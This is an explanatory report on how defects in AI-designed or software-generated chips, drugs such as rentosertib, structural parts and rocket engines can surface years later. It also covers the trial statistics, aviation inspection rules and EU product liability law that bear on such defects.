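Many of Intel's 13th- and 14th-generation desktop processors shared a flaw that could make them fail after months of use, even if they had passed every factory test. The first of these processors went on sale in October 2022, and by early 2024 users and game developers were reporting frequent crashes. Intel eventually traced the crashes to a circuit that distributes the clock signal inside each core. High voltage and temperature aged this circuit too quickly, and a fault in the microcode, the processor's built-in control code, made the processor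 request too much voltage.

### Failures traced to AI-made layouts

Nobody has publicly traced a failure in the field to an AI-made layout, and nobody has attributed the silent errors in data centres or the instability in Intel's processors to AI design.

This is weak evidence that such layouts are safe. The radio chips from Princeton and Southern California are research prototypes with little or no service history. AI-assisted digital chips have been in wide use for longer, but manufacturers rarely publish the causes of failures, and customers can't tell which software placed a given block.

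Google's experience shows how hard it would be to trace chip errors to an AI-designed layout. In its 2023 technical report on the Gemini models, Google wrote that it expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. Some of the processors were from a generation in which AlphaChip had placed some of the blocks. Google attributed the errors to faulty hardware and did not link them to the layout. To find a link, it would have to compare failure rates in AI-placed and human-placed blocks of the same age and type, and it has published no such comparison.

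### Repairing a delivered chip

A software developer can send every user a corrected program within hours, but a chip's wires and transistors cannot be changed after manufacture. Correcting the layout means designing new masks, the stencils used to project the pattern onto silicon, then waiting months for new chips and replacing the old ones.

In 1994, a mathematician noticed inconsistent results from Intel's Pentium processor, which had been on sale for more than a year. The processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions because a built-in table was missing five entries. Intel couldn't add the entries to chips that customers already owned, so it offered replacements and set aside $475 million to cover the cost.

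Manufacturers now design chips with some ways to work around flaws. Microcode can change how a processor carries out certain instructions, and other software can switch off a faulty feature or slow the clock. Intel used a microcode update in 2024 to stop its newer processors from requesting too much voltage. The update could protect healthy chips but not reverse ageing in damaged ones, and Intel extended the warranty by two years.

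A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic users can rewire after delivery, which makes it slower and less efficient than a chip built for a single task. The 2026 survey found that more bugs were reaching production in FPGA products.

A metal pattern in a radio amplifier has no logic that engineers could rewire. If it starts to pass the wrong frequencies as it ages or heats up, software might reduce the power or avoid part of the band, if the designers included those controls. A re-audit with a better simulator could reveal the flaw before it causes trouble. The manufacturer could then correct the next batch, but chips already soldered into cars and satellites would keep the old pattern.

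## A drug molecule designed with AI, in clinical trials

Chemists can draw every atom of a drug molecule, but they can't predict from its structure what the drug will do to a patient over ten years, because the molecule may act on many parts of the body besides the intended one. This was true long before AI, and medicine therefore relies on tests that work even if nobody understands the design. Rentosertib, a drug that the company Insilico Medicine designed with AI, is now going through these tests.

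Rentosertib is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Without treatment, half of patients die within about two to three years. Existing drugs slow the scarring but don't stop it.

### What AI did and what laboratories did

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico used one AI system to choose what the drug should act on and another to design molecules. The first system, PandaOmics, ranked genes using data from patients' lung tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of papers, trials and grant applications. The researchers limited the search mainly to kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off. TNIK ranked first. Earlier research had linked it to processes that cause scarring, but nobody had studied it as a target for treating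 IPF.

To test PandaOmics, the researchers trained it on data from before a certain date and checked whether it predicted the targets that drug companies took up later. This measures how well it predicts the industry's interest, not whether the targets work in patients.

The second system, Chemistry42, generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The early molecules blocked TNIK strongly, but liver extracts broke them down too quickly, they interfered with enzymes that process other drugs, and they barely dissolved. Further rounds of design and testing led to rentosertib.

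Laboratory tests then showed that rentosertib reduced signs of scarring in cells from three patients. In mice with chemically damaged lungs, two weeks of treatment reduced the scarred area by more than half. The researchers took about 18 months to find a target and choose a molecule for further development.

Rentosertib also blocks some other kinases, though less strongly than TNIK. Several of these play a part in scarring, so blocking them may help, but the effects are hard to predict. HCPLive (2026) reports a trial of pamufetinib, another kinase inhibitor for scarred lungs, in which 27.8% of patients on the higher dose had serious adverse events, compared with 15.0% of the control group. The investigators attributed the poor results on lung function partly to the drug's effects on unintended kinases.

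### The phase 2a trial

Rentosertib's first full safety trial involved 78 healthy volunteers, 24 of whom took the drug or a placebo daily for a week. Doctors then gave the drug to patients in a phase 2a trial, an early test of safety and possible benefit. *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2025.

Insilico Medicine reports that the trial had 71 patients at 22 sites in China. The researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or to one of three doses: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Treatment lasted 12 weeks. Each group had only 17 or 18 people.

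The trial mainly aimed to assess safety. At least one adverse event occurred in 71% of the placebo group and in 72% to 83% of the groups on the drug. The most common were diarrhoea and abnormal liver function, each in 14.8% of patients, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, an account from PUMCH, the hospital that led the trial. That is 8 of the 54 people who took rentosertib. Liver problems and diarrhoea were also the most common reasons for stopping treatment. All the adverse events cleared up after patients stopped.

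The researchers measured lung function by forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 60 mg group (95% confidence interval for the change: 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6). Based on these intervals, the difference of about 119 millilitres between the groups has a slightly larger margin of error, roughly 125, so it could be due to chance.

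The result is also surprisingly large. In two trials with a total of 1,066 patients, nintedanib, an approved IPF drug, differed from placebo by 94 and 125 millilitres over a whole year, according to *Disease Mechanisms and Therapeutic Advances in Idiopathic and Progressive Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Rentosertib may be an unusually good drug, but small trials often exaggerate benefits. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, said larger studies would have to confirm the findings.

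A Phase III trial of rentosertib, a drug designed with AI to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), is now under way. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) describes a plan to give 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose, so the trial cannot finish before late 2027.

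### How staged trials work

Before anyone takes a new drug, researchers usually test it in animals, typically a rodent and a larger species. They look for organ damage and use the results to choose a low starting dose for people. The drug then goes through three phases of trials in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives these typical figures, citing the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

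| Phase | Main question | People | Duration | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20–100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Does it work better than the alternative, and is it safe in larger numbers? | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | About 25–30% |

Starting a drug trial with few people limits the harm when animal tests are misleading. In 2006, six volunteers in London took TGN1412, an antibody that monkeys had tolerated at 500 times the dose. All six suffered life-threatening organ failure within hours. Researchers now usually give a risky new drug to one volunteer first and wait before treating the next.

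Doctors can't know how a particular patient would have fared without the drug, but the placebo group lets them estimate how patients would have fared on average. Because the trial assigns patients to the drug or the placebo at random, the two groups should be alike on average in age, severity of illness and everything else, including factors nobody has thought to measure. If their outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, that is evidence of the drug's effect. This reasoning doesn't depend on knowing how the drug works. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a full explanation of its effects.

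### Rare harms and slow harms

By the rule of three, if a particular harm didn't occur in any of the 54 people who took rentosertib in phase 2a, it could still affect up to about one patient in 18. Only 18 people took the highest dose, which is too few for the rule to be accurate, so the exact formula is needed for that group. It gives an upper limit of about 15%, or nearly one patient in six.

Larger trials can detect rarer harms. The table gives the chance that at least one patient in a trial is affected:

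| Patients taking the drug | Harm in 1 of 1,000 | Harm in 1 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 54 (rentosertib, phase 2a) | 5% | 0.5% |
| 160 (half of rentosertib's phase 3 trial) | 15% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 (a large programme) | 95% | 26% |

If 3,000 people take the drug in trials, a harm that affects one in 1,000 will probably appear in at least one of them, but a harm that affects one in 10,000 probably won't appear at all. If half a million people later take the drug, the rarer harm will affect about 50 of them.

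These figures assume that doctors would recognise that the drug caused a single case. That is plausible for sudden liver failure in a healthy young adult, but not for a heart attack in a 70-year-old. Suppose a drug raises the yearly risk of a heart attack from 2% to 3%. In a one-year trial with 1,500 people on the drug and 1,500 on placebo, the expected number of heart attacks would be 45 in the drug group and 30 in the placebo group. Such a trial has only about a 40% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. Among a million users, the drug would cause 10,000 extra heart attacks a year.

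Enrolling more patients in a trial won't reveal a harm that takes longer to develop than the trial lasts. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a trial of about 2,600 people found more heart attacks and strokes among those taking it. The difference became apparent only after about 18 months.

Few people take a drug for that long before approval. A 1994 international guideline on long-term drugs for conditions that aren't life-threatening recommends that about 1,500 people take the drug, at least 100 of them for a year. If none of those 100 has a particular serious reaction, it could still affect up to 3% of patients within a year, by the rule of three.

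### Surveillance after approval

Regulators keep collecting evidence after a drug goes on sale. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects, and analysts look for unusual patterns. If, for example, liver failure makes up 4% of the reports about one drug but 1% of the reports about others, analysts investigate further. The reports alone can't show how common the problem is, because many cases go unreported and the database doesn't record how many people took the drug without trouble. Health records and insurance claims can supply those numbers.

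The FDA can also require a company to run further studies. According to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, the agency has increasingly moved towards evaluating drugs throughout their time on the market. If it finds a harm, it can add a warning to the label, restrict who may take the drug or seek its withdrawal. The most serious risks go in a boxed warning at the top of the label.

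Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) tracked safety actions until February 2017 for the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. According to the abstract in katheride's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, 71 of the drugs (32.0%) had at least one safety action. The actions were 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. The median time from approval to a drug's first action was 4.2 years.

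This is some of the best evidence for any kind of artifact on how long defects take to surface, because researchers followed whole groups of drugs for a median of 11.7 years. But they measured the time until the regulator acted, and doctors may have noticed some harms earlier. Downing told Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, that linking medical records, insurance claims and later trials might reveal harms sooner.

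Some harms take much longer to appear. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier study's estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of receiving a new boxed warning or being withdrawn over 25 years. Only half of the new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, studied 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence of benefit, from 2011 to 2020. By April 2025, 36 of them (69.2%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. That rate is about twice the one in the older study by Downing and colleagues, but it doesn't show that the drugs were twice as dangerous, because Mooghali and colleagues also counted ordinary new warnings. At most 12 of the 52 drugs had an action of the kinds that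 Downing and colleagues counted.

Of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included a safety analysis, 12 had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for more analysis of drugs it already suspected of causing harm, but closer study probably also revealed harms that would otherwise have been missed.

IPF is rare, so studies of drugs for rare diseases are also relevant to rentosertib. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* found that 14.5% of such drugs approved from 1999 to 2018 had a serious safety event, on average 4.0 years after approval. That share may be low partly because few people take each drug. A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 may never appear if only 5,000 people use the drug.

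### How AI-designed candidates have done

By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug from the Japanese company Takeda. It beat Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu in a direct comparison, as Gardner (2026) reports in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*. The FDA is due to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

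If the FDA approves zasocitinib, people may still disagree about whether it is the first AI-designed drug. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't classify drugs by their use of AI in its approval records.

The most widely cited success rates come from Jayatunga and colleagues, who examined the drug pipelines of more than 100 AI companies. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the underlying counts as 21 successes among 24 candidates in phase 1 (about 87%) and 4 among 10 in phase 2.

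The numbers are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the phase 1 rate runs from about 69% to 96%, which just includes the FDA's figure of 70% for drugs in general. For phase 2 it runs from about 17% to 69%, so AI-designed drugs could be much better or much worse than other drugs at that stage. The sample also includes vaccines and old drugs for which AI had found a new use. More results should now be available, since IntuitionLabs cites a 2026 count of 117 AI-enabled candidates in human trials, 60 of which had completed phase 1.

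If the pattern is real, AI may be good at designing molecules that the body absorbs and tolerates, but no better than people at choosing targets that matter in a disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* interprets the figures this way. Another explanation is that AI companies have mostly chosen familiar targets and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* attributes this argument to Bender and colleagues.

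Individual failures are consistent with either view. The company Recursion reported limited benefit from its drug REC-994, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that another candidate, DSP-1181, was dropped by its developers despite a good safety record in phase 1. Companies also abandon drugs for commercial reasons, so a stopped programme doesn't always mean the molecule was bad.

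Success in phase 1 is weak evidence that a drug has no latent harms. About 18 healthy people took rentosertib in a week-long test of daily doses. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 had less than a 2% chance of appearing in a group that small, and a harm that takes a year to develop could not have appeared in a week. Designers also select molecules using laboratory measures such as solubility and effects on liver enzymes. This selection may raise the pass rate in phase 1 without reducing the harms those measures miss.

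### Regulators on AI evidence and AI-designed molecules

Drug regulators have written rules for AI that produces evidence about a drug, but no special rules for molecules that AI designs. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI models that support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance explicitly excludes drug discovery.

Under the draft, a company first states what question the model will help answer and what part its output will play. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how heavily the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. The company plans tests to match that risk, runs them, documents the results and judges whether the model is good enough for the purpose. One FDA example is a model that predicts which trial participants have a low risk of a life-threatening side effect and can go home instead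 of staying in hospital for monitoring. The model is high-risk because a participant it wrongly sends home could have the side effect with no doctor nearby.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) takes a similar position. In a 2024 paper on AI, it described the use of AI in drug discovery as a low regulatory risk, because a poor choice of molecule mainly costs the company money. Stricter standards apply if the AI's results become part of the evidence for approval. In March 2025 the EMA accepted evidence from AIM-NASH, an AI tool that helps pathologists assess liver samples in trials. In January 2026 the two agencies jointly published ten principles for AI that generates or analyses evidence, including a clear purpose for each model, documented data and continued monitoring of its performance.

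A molecule must therefore pass the same tests whether a person or an AI designed it. This seems reasonable, because a trial measures what happens to patients either way. The novelty of a target such as TNIK is a better reason for extra testing than the use of AI, because doctors have less experience to draw on when a drug acts on a new target, whether a person or an AI chose it.

A large increase in the number of candidates could still weaken the system. Under the usual statistical standard, a drug with no effect has about a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial in a trial. If companies tested 1,000 useless drugs in one trial each, about 25 would pass. Requiring success in two independent trials, as the FDA has traditionally done, would reduce the expected number below one.

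AI could also weaken the checks if it replaces some of the tests. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing for some drugs, starting with certain antibodies, and to use more alternatives such as human cells and AI models of toxicity. Animal tests are imperfect, as TGN1412 showed, and the alternatives may be better. But if a model that designs molecules and a model that predicts their toxicity learn from the same data, their errors may be correlated.

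### Years of testing for each molecule

Rentosertib's designers needed about 18 months to choose a target and a molecule. The first volunteer took a tiny dose in November 2021, and the first phase 3 patient took the drug almost five years later. Even if the current trial goes perfectly, testing in people will have taken at least six years, four times as long as the design work.

Cancer drugs take even longer. According to figures cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, trials in all three phases take 10.8 years on average and cost $670.8 million, including the cost of failed programmes and of capital. Fewer than 5% of candidates get through all three phases.

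Better software can shorten the preparation and analysis of a trial, but not a year-long treatment period. Patients are also scarce. Ren and colleagues cite an estimate of 6.8 new IPF cases per 100,000 people a year in the US, or about 23,000 at its current population. If AI produced 50 promising IPF drugs and each needed a phase 3 trial as large as rentosertib's, the trials would need 16,000 patients. Many people with IPF are too ill to take part or would not want to risk receiving a placebo.

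## Structural parts and rocket engines generated by software

Engineers can predict how a metal bracket will behave far better than chemists can predict what a drug will do. They can calculate how the bracket bends under a known load, then shake or break a copy to check. Listing every load it will bear over twenty years is harder. Software now generates some parts directly from such a list, so omitting a load can matter more than before.

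### NASA's evolved structures

Ryan McClelland, an engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, calls his generated brackets and mounts "evolved structures". According to *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2022), an engineer marks the surfaces a part must include, such as the metal around its bolt holes, and the spaces it must avoid, such as the path of a light beam. The engineer also enters the loads, the material, the manufacturing method and usually a target mass. Commercial software then determines the shape.

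It does this by topology optimisation, which McClelland (2023) sets out step by step in a presentation also called *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*. The software fills the available space with small cubes and calculates the stress in each, a method called finite element analysis. It then removes cubes that carry little stress, recalculates, and repeats until the design stops improving.

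The method is a search guided by the equations of mechanics and needs no training on earlier designs. NASA's publicity nevertheless describes the parts as "designed by an artificial intelligence". Machine learning has since been added at an earlier step. McClelland told Holmes, in *Text-to-spaceship*, that engineers can now describe a part to a chatbot, which writes the optimiser's input file. NASA's *AI/ML STIG Seminar* (2026) describes progress from balloon brackets to full payload designs.

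One of the brackets holds a movable mirror on EXCITE, a telescope that flies under a balloon. The bracket had to hold a 1.35 kg assembly when the parachute opened, under loads of ten times the assembly's weight vertically and three times sideways. Its lowest natural frequency had to be above 100 hertz so that the telescope's coolers wouldn't make it vibrate strongly. The target mass was 0.2 kg. Two engineers spent two days on the problem, while the software took about an hour after half an hour of preparation.

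| Design | Mass | Lowest frequency | Highest stress | Could a workshop make it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, first version | 0.59 kg | 137 Hz | 26.3 MPa | Yes |
| Human, third version | 0.27 kg | 65 Hz | 103 MPa | With difficulty |
| Human, fourth version | 0.18 kg | 108 Hz | 60.7 MPa | No |
| Generated, milled | 0.20 kg | 147 Hz | 14.8 MPa | Yes |
| Generated, 3D-printed | 0.20 kg | 177 Hz | 11.2 MPa | Yes |

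This comparison covers a single part, and McClelland, who promotes the method, did the stress analysis for the human designs. The tests of the finished brackets are stronger evidence. The lowest frequencies of three brackets were within 3% of the predictions, and the brackets failed only at loads far higher than predicted. But the calculations wrongly predicted that the printed brackets would be stronger than the milled one. McClelland suggests that the data on the printed alloys may have been less accurate.

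EXCITE flew for just over ten hours on 31 August 2024. Rehm, Altermatt and colleagues (2026), in *The EXoplanet Climate Infrared TElescope (EXCITE)*, report that the team recovered the telescope without significant damage. Its next flight, over Antarctica, was planned for the southern summer of 2026–27. McClelland (2024), in *Evolved Structures*, also listed parts planned for Dragonfly, a mission to Saturn's moon Titan.

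### Noyron's rocket engines

LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, generates whole rocket engines with software called Noyron. *LEAP 71’s AI-Designed Rocket Engine Passes First Hot-Fire Test* calls Noyron an AI model. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* says the software turns performance requirements into manufacture-ready designs by "embedding physics-based reasoning". This suggests that people wrote engineering rules and formulas into the program, which applies them to each new specification. Engineers can read and correct such rules, but a mistaken rule could put the same flaw into every engine.

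The first Noyron engine burned kerosene and liquid oxygen and produced 5 kilonewtons of thrust. It completed its tests in Britain, including a long burn. LEAP 71 later fired two methane engines of 20 kilonewtons each, enough thrust to lift about two tonnes. It did so less than three weeks after setting their specifications. The one with a conventional bell-shaped nozzle ran steadily at its intended pressure and thrust, with a combustion efficiency above 93%, according to *LEAP 71 Tests Two 3D Printed Methane Rocket Engines in Weeks*. The company told TCT Magazine's Davies that Noyron's kerosene engines now worked first time and that it was close to achieving the same with methane.

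In March 2026, Aspire Space (2026) announced that a 200-kilonewton Noyron engine for its reusable Oryx spacecraft had been manufactured, with firing tests due later in the year. These reports describe engines on test stands, not in service. A test firing can show that an engine starts and runs steadily, but an engine for a reusable spacecraft must also survive repeated heating and cooling.

### Why mechanical flaws take time to appear

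Repeated heating and cooling is one cause of fatigue, in which many small loads gradually crack a part that could easily withstand any one of them. For many metals, a crack's growth per load cycle is roughly C(Δσ√(πa))^m, where a is the crack's length, Δσ is how much the stress changes in each cycle, and C and m depend on the material. If m is 4, a 10% larger change in stress makes a crack grow about 1.46 times as fast (1.1⁴), which shortens the part's life by about a third. An error in the expected loads can therefore be too small to matter in a strength test but have a large effect after ten years.

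Corrosion thins metal or leaves pits where cracks can start. Creep is the slow stretching of a material under a steady load. In metals it happens mainly at high temperatures, so it affects engines more than brackets. Vibrating a new bracket for a few minutes reveals little about corrosion or creep.

A part may also be sound until it bears a load nobody planned for. For instance, a technician making a repair might use a bracket as a handhold in the bracket's ninth year.

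### How an optimiser removes spare strength

An optimiser can make a part much weaker against loads missing from its specification without weakening it against the specified ones. Suppose a bar sticks out from a wall and carries a weight at its end. Its strength against a vertical load is proportional to its width times the square of its height, and its strength against a sideways load is proportional to its height times the square of its width. For a bar 20 mm wide and 20 mm high, both products are 20 × 20² = 8,000.

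If the engineer lists only the vertical load, an optimiser might make the bar 5 mm wide and 40 mm high. The vertical score is still 5 × 40² = 8,000, and the bar weighs half as much as the square one. But the sideways score falls to 40 × 5² = 1,000, an eighth of what it was. The optimiser didn't preserve the sideways strength because the listed load didn't require it.

A safety factor doesn't solve this problem. Designing for twice every listed load makes the bar stronger vertically, but still doesn't require it to withstand any sideways load, because none was listed.

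McClelland warns in *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications* that when a structure holds components with very different loads, such as one of 10 kg and one of 0.5 kg, NASA's software sometimes leaves the lighter one's mounting points unconnected. The engineer must then enter a larger load for those points or connect them by hand. The guide also notes that joining neighbouring bolt mounts gives the load an extra path but can add mass.

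The loss of margin depends on the goal. If the goal is minimum mass, the software removes material until it reaches the safety factor or another stated limit. The guide generally favours setting a target mass and maximising stiffness, which often leaves stresses low, as in the EXCITE bracket.

McClelland argues that human designs are no more robust against unplanned loads than generated ones. EXCITE's flight gives this some support. The telescope could tilt through only about a third of its intended range, probably because aluminium housings shrank in the cold and deformed the steel bearings inside them, and Rehm and colleagues do not describe the housings as generated parts. Human designers also overlook conditions, but they often leave spare strength by accident, for example by using a standard square bar.

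### Sleipner A

In 1991 a faulty computer analysis led to the loss of the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform. The base had to float while ships towed it to sea, so its designers couldn't simply thicken the walls. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *FAILURE OF AN OFFSHORE PLATFORM* explains that such structures therefore have rather low safety factors.

The designers used finite element analysis to calculate the forces in the walls between the base's hollow cells. According to an extract from a report by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, the analysis underestimated the shear stresses by 47%. Shear stress tends to make one part of a wall slide past the next. The walls were too weak for the real stresses, although they could withstand the calculated ones. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) adds that the steel reinforcement was poorly arranged.

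On 23 August, engineers were lowering the Sleipner platform's base into a fjord to test it before fitting the deck. A cell wall cracked, and water came in faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank and broke up, causing a loss of about $700 million. The builder later confirmed the cause by testing eight full-scale sections, according to Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

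The base failed about 15 metres deeper than it would sit in normal operation and about 5 metres short of the depth needed to fit the deck. Without the deeper test, it might have stood at sea for years with much less reserve strength than its owners believed.

A more careful finite element analysis after the accident predicted failure at 62 metres, close to the actual 65. But a rough hand calculation could have exposed the error during design. NAFEMS, an association of engineers who use such software, recommends in *NBC Number 06 (April 2016)* that these forces be estimated by hand where possible. At 65 metres, seawater exerts a pressure of about 650 kilopascals. The force on a strip of wall one metre high that spans four metres between its supports is therefore 650 × 4 = 2,600 kilonewtons, and each support carries half, or 1,300 kilonewtons. A computer result 47% too low would be about 690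 kilonewtons, a large enough difference for a rough estimate to reveal.

The hand calculation is useful because it doesn't depend on how the computer model divides up the wall. A second run of the same model would repeat the error, an extreme case of correlated errors.

NASA requires a stress analysis more detailed than the optimiser's before anyone makes a generated part, and specialists examine parts intended for flight more thoroughly. The detailed analysis can find stress peaks that the optimiser misses because it models the part as coarse cubes. But the software copies the loads from the optimiser, so if someone enters 1 g instead of 10 g, both calculations will use the wrong figure. McClelland sees fewer handovers between designers, analysts and machinists as an advantage because handovers cause mistakes, but they also give another person a chance to question the numbers.

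### How aviation manages cracks

Aircraft makers design a wing to withstand 1.5 times the highest load expected in service, but they can't prove that it will never crack, so they also plan for cracks. Since 1978, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required new types of airplane to be damage-tolerant, according to its *Airworthiness standards*. A damage-tolerant structure with a growing crack stays strong enough until inspectors can find the crack. The FAA's *AC 25.571-1* (1978) recommends giving the load several paths through the structure, including features that stop cracks, and using materials in which cracks grow slowly.

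The growth formula helps engineers decide when to inspect. If *m* is 4, growth per flight is proportional to the square of the crack's length. Suppose a 1 mm manufacturing flaw grows to *a* mm after 40,000 × (1 − 1/*a*) flights. It reaches 5 mm, the smallest length that inspectors can reliably detect, after 32,000 flights. It reaches 20 mm, when the part may break, after 38,000 flights, so inspectors have 6,000 flights in which to find it.

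Inspections every 3,000 flights give two chances to find a crack, in case the first inspection misses it. But if the changes in stress are 10% larger than expected, the part may break after about 26,000 flights, so a first inspection at 30,000 would be too late. Inspections must therefore start well before the point when calculations predict danger. An FAA rule (1998) based the timing of the first inspection on how long a crack takes to grow from a manufacturing defect that the factory is likely to miss.

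Inspection doesn't suit every part. The FAA's *AC 25.571-1D* allows an exception for parts such as landing gear, where damage tolerance may be impractical. Manufacturers can instead use analysis and tests to show that the part will last for a fixed service life, after which operators replace it. Manufacturers also can't rely on inspections alone where many small cracks may form at once. They must show that such widespread cracking is unlikely before the airplane reaches a stated limit of flights or hours.

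Topology optimisation can reduce damage tolerance by removing backup load paths, which add mass but are needed only if the main path breaks. Engineers can address this by requiring the part to carry its load with any one strut missing. This adds mass and requires another calculation for each strut. Spacecraft such as Dragonfly cannot be regularly inspected after launch, so their design margin and pre-launch checks have to be enough.

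### Rules for generated parts and their service record

The FAA's damage-tolerance rules apply to a structure whether a person or a program designed it. The agency's 2024 roadmap on AI safety mainly concerns AI used in aircraft and aviation operations, not software that designs brackets. NASA likewise checks evolved structures with its usual analysis, inspections and tests. It requires extra checks for 3D-printed metal parts because of how they are made, regardless of whether software designed them.

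These accounts of evolved structures and Noyron don't mention any generated part failing in service, but the parts have seen very little use. EXCITE's ten-hour flight is too short to reveal much about fatigue or corrosion. McClelland told Holmes that NASA had applied the method more than 60 times, though many of those parts may never have flown. Even if 60 had each completed one flight without failing, their failure rate could still be as high as 5% per flight by the rule of three.

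## European liability law for defects that appear years after sale

Aviation rules require operators to look for cracks before a part breaks. Most products are not inspected this way after sale, and their makers worry about late defects mainly because an injured person may sue. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985 and sets new rules for these lawsuits, which start to apply on 9 December 2026.

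The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text applied to products placed on the market after 9 December, and the old directive to those placed on the market before 9 December, so neither covered products placed on the market on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. The law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve other countries had draft laws, and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. People generally can't enforce a directive against a company, so claimants in a late country may have to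 rely on the old national law for a while.

### Who pays, and for what

The directive defines a product as any movable item and explicitly includes software. It also includes digital files that a machine can use to make an object, such as the file for a 3D-printed bracket. A company counts as the manufacturer even if it had someone else design the product, so it can't avoid a claim by pointing out that an AI did the design.

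Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's flaws.

An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but they don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. It isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

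The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover property or data that people use only for work, and companies can't claim under it for their own losses. A payroll program that underpays staff for years would therefore fall outside it. The law professor Gerhard Wagner told the German parliament that wrong medical advice from a chatbot would also fall outside it, because information doesn't count as a product (Wagner (2026), in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*).

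### Three time limits

An injured person has three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. If a defect takes six years to surface, those six years don't count toward the limit.

The law also cuts off claims ten years after the manufacturer placed the product on the market, even if no one has noticed the defect by then. If the time a defect takes to surface is exponentially distributed with a mean of three years, about 4% of defects surface after the cut-off, and if the mean is ten years, 37% do.

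The cut-off rises to 25 years if the person couldn't sue earlier because the injury was slow to appear. This helps with slow harms like those that drug regulators watch for, so someone whose lungs deteriorate over 15 years because of a drug may still have a claim. The extension doesn't cover sudden accidents caused by old software faults. If a rare input makes a machine crush someone in its twelfth year, that person has no claim, even if the flaw was in the software from the first day.

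### Proof when nobody can audit the design

Proving a defect is difficult if the product contains a million lines of code that no person has read. To help claimants, the directive allows a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as source code and test results, once a claim is plausible. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

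If technical or scientific complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove a defect or its role in the damage, the claimant only has to show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. This is considerably easier than meeting the usual standard in Germany, where courts have to be firmly convinced of a fact. The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

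Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. In a 1997 case about the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the standard is the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, not the usual practice in the manufacturer's industry.

Wagner knows of no case in 40 years in which a manufacturer won with this defence under Germany's product liability law. But for most of that time the law did not clearly cover software, and few products had designs that people couldn't understand.

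### A garage door in its ninth year

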